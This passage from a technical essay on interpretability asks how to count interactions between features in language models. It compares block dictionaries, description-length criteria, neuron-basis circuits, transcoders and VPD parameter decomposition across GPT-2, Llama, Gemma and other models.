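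Dalili and Mahdavi instead use a dictionary of blocks, each with several directions. In GPT-2, they used 4,096 blocks of six. The encoder calculates six numbers for each block and keeps only the 20 blocks whose numbers are largest overall. An active block counts once toward this limit even if it uses all six directions, so sparsity no longer favours splitting a feature. In an idealised setting with a single feature, they prove that the best solution represents the feature with one block. They have not extended the proof to several features at once.

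On artificial data with four features active at a time, an ordinary dictionary with 64 active directions used about 32 of its directions to represent a 16-dimensional feature. With only 32 active, it used 647 and still captured less than half of the feature's variance. The block dictionaries used 1.2 blocks of width 16, or 2.1 blocks of width 8. In Mistral-7B, 77 features of an ordinary dictionary responded to the names of months, compared with eight blocks, although the ordinary dictionary had twice as many directions. In one of those blocks, the months formed a ring in calendar order.

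The GPT-2 block dictionary also had less absorption than the ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries at the same L0 of 120. For families of concepts such as countries and colours, absorption averaged 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for the best alternative. But its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions slightly less well, and short descriptions of its blocks predicted less accurately when the blocks would fire.

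GPT-2's 120 active directions form 7,140 pairs, but grouping them into 20 blocks of six leaves only 190 pairs to count. Of the 7,140 pairs, 300 lie inside blocks, so any interactions there become part of a block's separate effect. For example, one GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, and a count of interactions between blocks would miss any interactions among these. The other 6,840 pairs lie between blocks, 36 for each pair of blocks. The interaction between two blocks is therefore a six-by-six matrix, which can contain up to six unrelated patterns even though it counts as one interaction.

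Researchers choose the block width, and their choice can change the count as much as dictionary size does. If blocks are so narrow that a feature needs two of them, its interactions can multiply again. A single block as wide as the whole activation vector would leave no interactions to count. Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that shrinks unused dimensions, but it only partly corrects for excess width. In a test with blocks of width 10, it reduced the effective dimension of blocks that represented one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still above the 1 they needed.

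### Choosing the size by description length

Dictionary size could also come from a general principle. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. Among dictionaries that are equally accurate, they prefer the one that needs the fewest bits. If each active feature's strength takes B bits, and naming one of m features takes log₂ m bits, a token needs at most about

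L0 × (B + log₂ m)

bits. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs about 1,405 bits, while sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376. The formula also counts against the extreme dictionary with one feature for every possible 128-token text, which would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in brackets instead of adding them.)

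Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. A medium-sized dictionary, whose features looked like pen strokes, gave the shortest description. Features looked like whole digits in much larger dictionaries and like small fragments in much smaller ones.

They also use description length to decide when composition is worthwhile. Suppose properties A and B are each either present or absent. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or three exclusive features for "only A", "only B" and "A and B". The second dictionary always has a lower L0. If a feature is active with probability p, sending whether it is active takes on average

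H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Writing q for the probability that both properties are present, the two dictionaries need

H(p_A) + H(p_B) and H(p_A − q) + H(p_B − q) + H(q)

Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. One feature for each takes 0.938 bits in total. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens, and three features (A alone, B alone, and both together) take 0.954 bits, so the extra feature isn't worth adding. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, the three features take 0.859 bits. The two options break even when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of roughly 0.16.

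These formulas leave out the network's later layers, which is a problem for counting interactions. The criterion's choice between the two dictionaries depends on how often A and B occur together, regardless of how strongly they interact.

The result also depends on the code. These formulas assume that we send each feature separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues justify by the need to understand features one at a time. But the two dictionaries contain the same information, so a code that used all the dependencies between features would need the same number of bits for both. A smaller change would be to send "bird" only when "animal" is active. Keeping the broad feature then always gives a shorter description than separate features for "bird" and "any other animal", although the sparsity penalty favours the separate features.

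In practice, choosing a dictionary size means choosing an acceptable error. If we apply the first formula to Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 dictionaries, with 7 bits per strength, the description length rises steadily with dictionary size, from about 580 to 1,040 bits, while the error falls. The criterion therefore selects the smallest dictionary that meets whatever error we allow. A fairer test would adjust the sparsity of each dictionary until all eight had the same error. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, published a year later, uses entropy to count features, not to choose a dictionary size.

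### Do the groups hide differences that matter?

Grouping can hide interactions that the larger dictionary revealed. When interactions between two groups' child features have opposite signs and cancel, the groups seem not to interact. Features with similar inputs can also have opposite effects on the output. On the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues found that switching off a cluster for Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, while switching off a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised it to 98.4%. A group containing both clusters would show only their net effect.

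How often this happens depends on the grouping method. When Arora and colleagues used k-means, a standard algorithm, to make 16 groups, 14.4% of the neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output they examined. Their own method reduced this to 0.1%, because it gives zero similarity to neurons whose effects on the output point in opposite directions. But this comparison covers only the neurons' separate effects, and two features with the same separate effect can still interact differently with a third.

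Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether a block preserves the differences between members of a family, for example whether the six numbers in a weekday block identify which day the text mentions. Averaged over ten families of concepts, a single block identified the right member 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for up to six features of the best ordinary dictionary. So the block still contains the differences between family members, but the test doesn't show whether later layers use them in an interaction.

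A direct test would measure the children's interactions separately and compare them with the group's. For exclusive children, the scaled singular values can be used for this, since any drop in their total squared strength after grouping comes from differences between the children. Measuring every pair would defeat the purpose of grouping, since two groups of 26 features contain 676 pairs, but a random sample might be enough. The result would apply only to the outputs and text in the test, and someone would have to set the largest acceptable difference. That threshold would be in units of the network's output, unlike a number of clusters or a block width.

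## Can interactions be counted among the network's own parts instead?

Researchers can't choose how many neurons a trained network has. A model with four layers of 3,072 neurons has 12,288 neurons and about 75 million possible pairs. Many researchers stopped using neurons as units of analysis because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several papers from 2026 argue that this was premature. A different 2026 method divides a network's weights into pieces, and the number of pieces it uses seems to stay the same when more are available. Both approaches make the units depend less on the researcher, but counting interactions among them still involves choices.

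### What the network fixes

A neuron passes a weighted sum of its block's input through a non-linear function. In a gated layer, it also multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and writes to.

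Neurons are fixed units because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. If we mixed their inputs into new combinations before applying the function, we would get a different network. The residual stream has no such units, because we could rotate its axes and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing any output.

The definition of an interaction also applies to neurons, but it is harder to say which neurons are active. In most current language models, a neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so without a threshold, all 4.7 million pairs in a layer of 3,072 neurons count as active on every token.

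### How many neurons does a behaviour need?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons, that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, is separate from *ADAG*. Each example pairs an opening such as "The parents" with a counterfactual, "The parent". The output g is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one ("are" over "is").

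They scored every neuron for its contribution to g, kept the k neurons with the highest scores, and set all the others to their average activation. They then calculated

faithfulness = (g with only the circuit − g with no neurons) ÷ (g of the whole model − g with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. A second measure, completeness, is the same ratio with the circuit at its average and everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness guards against backups, because the behaviour would survive the loss of the circuit if other neurons could take over.

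A circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures when tested on sentences that Arora and colleagues had not used to choose it. Circuits of similar size were needed with public SAEs that had eight times as many features as the activations have entries. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, partly because those comparisons used the entries of the MLP block's output rather than its neurons. Circuits made of those entries had to be about 100 times larger.

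The scoring method also mattered. With Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient of g at several points between the counterfactual and the original activation, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. The gap closed with RelP, a newer method that holds parts of each non-linear step constant at their values on the actual input and takes a single gradient. So the architecture determines which neurons exist, but the size of a circuit depends on the scoring method, what replaces a deleted neuron, how much faithfulness is required, and whether one neuron at two token positions counts twice, as it does here.

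Two hundred neurons form 19,900 pairs, but RelP can't show how many of those pairs interact. When two quantities multiply, it gives half the credit to each. If the output is x₁x₂ and both equal 1, each gets a score of ½. The scores add up to the right total, but the interaction looks like two separate effects. Finding the interactions would take about 20,000 deletion runs per prompt, which is feasible for a simple task like this one. It would be much harder for behaviours that need thousands of neurons.

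### Transcoder features that are neurons in disguise

A transcoder learns its own features to approximate an MLP block, and these need not resemble the block's neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many do. The paper compared each feature's encoder and decoder directions with those of every neuron, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units because each responds to a different input direction. A feature counts as a neuron feature if both of its directions have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same unit. In most of the 13 public transcoders examined, such features formed a distinct cluster, which gave some guidance on where to set the threshold.

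In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were most common in the largest model, which has more neurons for a dictionary of the same size.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each with 64 active features per token. They checked which features recurred, meaning that they had a strong match in a second training run. The last column shows the recurring features that were not neuron features.

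| Dictionary size | Neuron features | Features that recur in another run | Recurring features that are not neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 9,800 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 10,200 | 13,000 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 11,800 | 16,500 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 20,400 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 22,000 | 11,500 |

The dictionary grew about 30-fold, while the number of neuron features grew by less than 50% and fell at the largest size. The network seems to limit this number, since 93% of the layer's neurons already had a matching feature at 256,000 features and the share rose no further. Only about 2% of the features in the largest dictionary recurred in another run. Most of the pairs a larger dictionary adds therefore involve features that a second run would not reproduce.

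Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. They also find that the other features match the block's local input-output behaviour poorly and stay closer to their random starting weights. But the last column of the table rises fivefold, and at the largest dictionary size half of the recurring features are not neuron features, so larger dictionaries seem to find some reproducible structure that single neurons don't capture.

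Two-word phrases are one example. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching feature and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Neuron features are also rare in the early layers of most models.

Restricting a count to neuron features wouldn't make it independent of dictionary size either. In the smallest dictionary compared, neuron features account for 25% of activations, or about 16 of the 64 active features, which form 120 pairs. In the largest, they account for 12.8%, or about eight features, which form roughly 30 pairs. A neuron feature also typically fires only about a third as often as its neuron, so counts among neuron features would differ from counts among neurons on the same text.

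### Does each neuron have one job?

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, a human rater gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

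The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how far researchers look into weak activations and on what they count as one thing. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher could count these as one thing or several, much as a dictionary could represent them with one feature or several.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream instead of by what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. They report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not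 of neurons, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's estimate.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, traces what drives each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output, then groups these uses into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated uses. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the more traditional view that many neurons are polysemantic, and writes several descriptions for one neuron.

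A polysemantic neuron might raise a partner's effect in one role and lower it in another, so that its average interaction is zero and a count based on averages misses it. Counting each role separately would fix this, but then someone has to decide how finely to divide a neuron's roles, and one neuron can become many units.

The count also depends heavily on the threshold for calling a neuron active. Tigges and colleagues' model sends each token through only a few of its MLP blocks, called experts. Deleting all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Those 320 neurons form 51,040 pairs per layer, about ten times as many as a hundred active dictionary features form.

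inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. That makes roughly 400 times as many active pairs, and a different limit on the loss would change all of these numbers.

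### When one concept needs several neurons

Evidence that every neuron in a network has a single purpose doesn't rule out that the network spreads each concept over several neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

Facts seem to be spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If one concept is spread over eight neurons and another over five, a single interaction between the concepts can appear as 40 interactions between neurons. Splitting causes the same multiplication when child features fire together. But two researchers would get the same neuron count if they used the same output, text and threshold.

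Neurons can also specialize as networks grow. Cammarata trained versions of the image-recognition network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars. Two networks that behave alike could therefore have very different numbers of interacting neurons. Each count would describe its own network, but comparing them would raise the same problem as comparing counts from two dictionaries.

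### Dividing up the weights

Neurons exist only in MLP blocks, so a count of neuron pairs leaves out attention. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a method called VPD that covers both by dividing the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term is a subcomponent. It measures how much of the input lies along v and writes that amount along u. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. The researcher chooses the number of subcomponents, C, which can exceed the number of rows or columns in the matrix.

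A separate network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 on every token. An importance of 0 means that anyone should be able to delete the subcomponent, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. To enforce this, training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and Δ by a number between 0 and 1. It draws some of these multipliers at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. The loss has five terms:

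L = β₁(error under damaging multipliers) + β₂(error under random multipliers) + β₃(total importance) + β₄(frequency penalty) + β₅(size of Δ)

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position. Keeping only the subcomponents needed at each position raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training.

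One attention layer used 15 subcomponents for queries and 48 for keys. Each attention score sums one term per query-key pair, so there are only 720 pairs to examine, although a pair's strength depends on the attention head and the distance between the tokens. Some pairs overlap. For example, one key subcomponent responds to "it" and another to "there", "here" and "it", and both interact with the same query subcomponent, which responds to forms of "to be". A phrase like "it is" can therefore involve two interactions that do much the same thing.

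### Do subcomponents split?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original capacity, or about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. (The figure of 9,972 uses a different cutoff for "in use".) Transcoders for the same model used nearly all their features whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This is the most direct evidence so far of a set of units whose number does not grow with capacity.

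The loss discourages copying because the pieces have to add up to the original weights. Suppose three copies of uvᵀ, each for a different kind of base64 text, replaced one subcomponent. They add up to 3uvᵀ, so Δ has to contribute −2uvᵀ. When only one copy is needed, the multipliers on the other two and on Δ can vary, so the network can receive anything from −1 to 3 times the right contribution, which raises the output error.

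Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD avoids splitting in principle as well as in practice, but a simple example suggests otherwise. Let the activations be b + l on base64 letters and b + d on base64 digits, with all three directions at right angles and of length one. A subcomponent that reads b could split into two that read

½(b + l − d) and ½(b − l + d)

The two add up to the original. The first is 1 on letters and 0 on digits, and the second is the reverse, so deleting whichever one is 0 does not change the sum.

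This split even lowers the frequency penalty, which adds about N log₂(1 + N) for a subcomponent needed on N tokens in a batch. One subcomponent needed on 300 tokens adds about 2,470, while two needed on 150 each add about 2,170 in total. But if l also occurs in ordinary words, the two subcomponents read ½ and −½ there. Deleting only one would change the output, so both become important on text where the original did nothing. The flat count suggests that splits like this are rare, or that they had already happened at the smallest capacity tested. Either way, the weights β₃ and β₄ could affect where the count levels off.

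### Six parts or 150?

Even with a stable set of subcomponents, the number that take part in a particular behaviour can depend on how the search is done. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that let the model predict "her" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown". They found six, which form 15 pairs, when the search set every subcomponent classed as unimportant to its lowest permitted level. When the prediction also had to withstand damaging multipliers, they found 150, which form 11,175 pairs.

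The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Using the six subcomponents alone raised this to 0.895, but applying damaging multipliers to the rest of the network lowered it to below 0.0005. With the set of 150, damaging multipliers lowered it only to 0.443. The smaller set is enough to produce the word, but it omits parts that suppress other predictions.

Researchers must also choose how much damage to allow. Across the whole model, a 20-step search for damaging multipliers changed the predictions by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, and a 160-step search changed them by 25. Deleting every weight matrix changes them by 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but this leaves it unclear how much robustness to require, and a stricter test would probably enlarge the set again.

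One of their experiments makes it possible to calculate an interaction directly. After "<u,v", the model closes the bracket with a probability of 0.547. Deleting one subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, deleting another lowers it to 0.243, and deleting both lowers it to 0.046. In probabilities, the interaction is

0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = 0.19

In log-odds, the two deletions lower the output by 1.86 and 1.32 separately and by 3.22 together. The interaction is only −0.03, so almost any count that used log-odds would exclude this pair.
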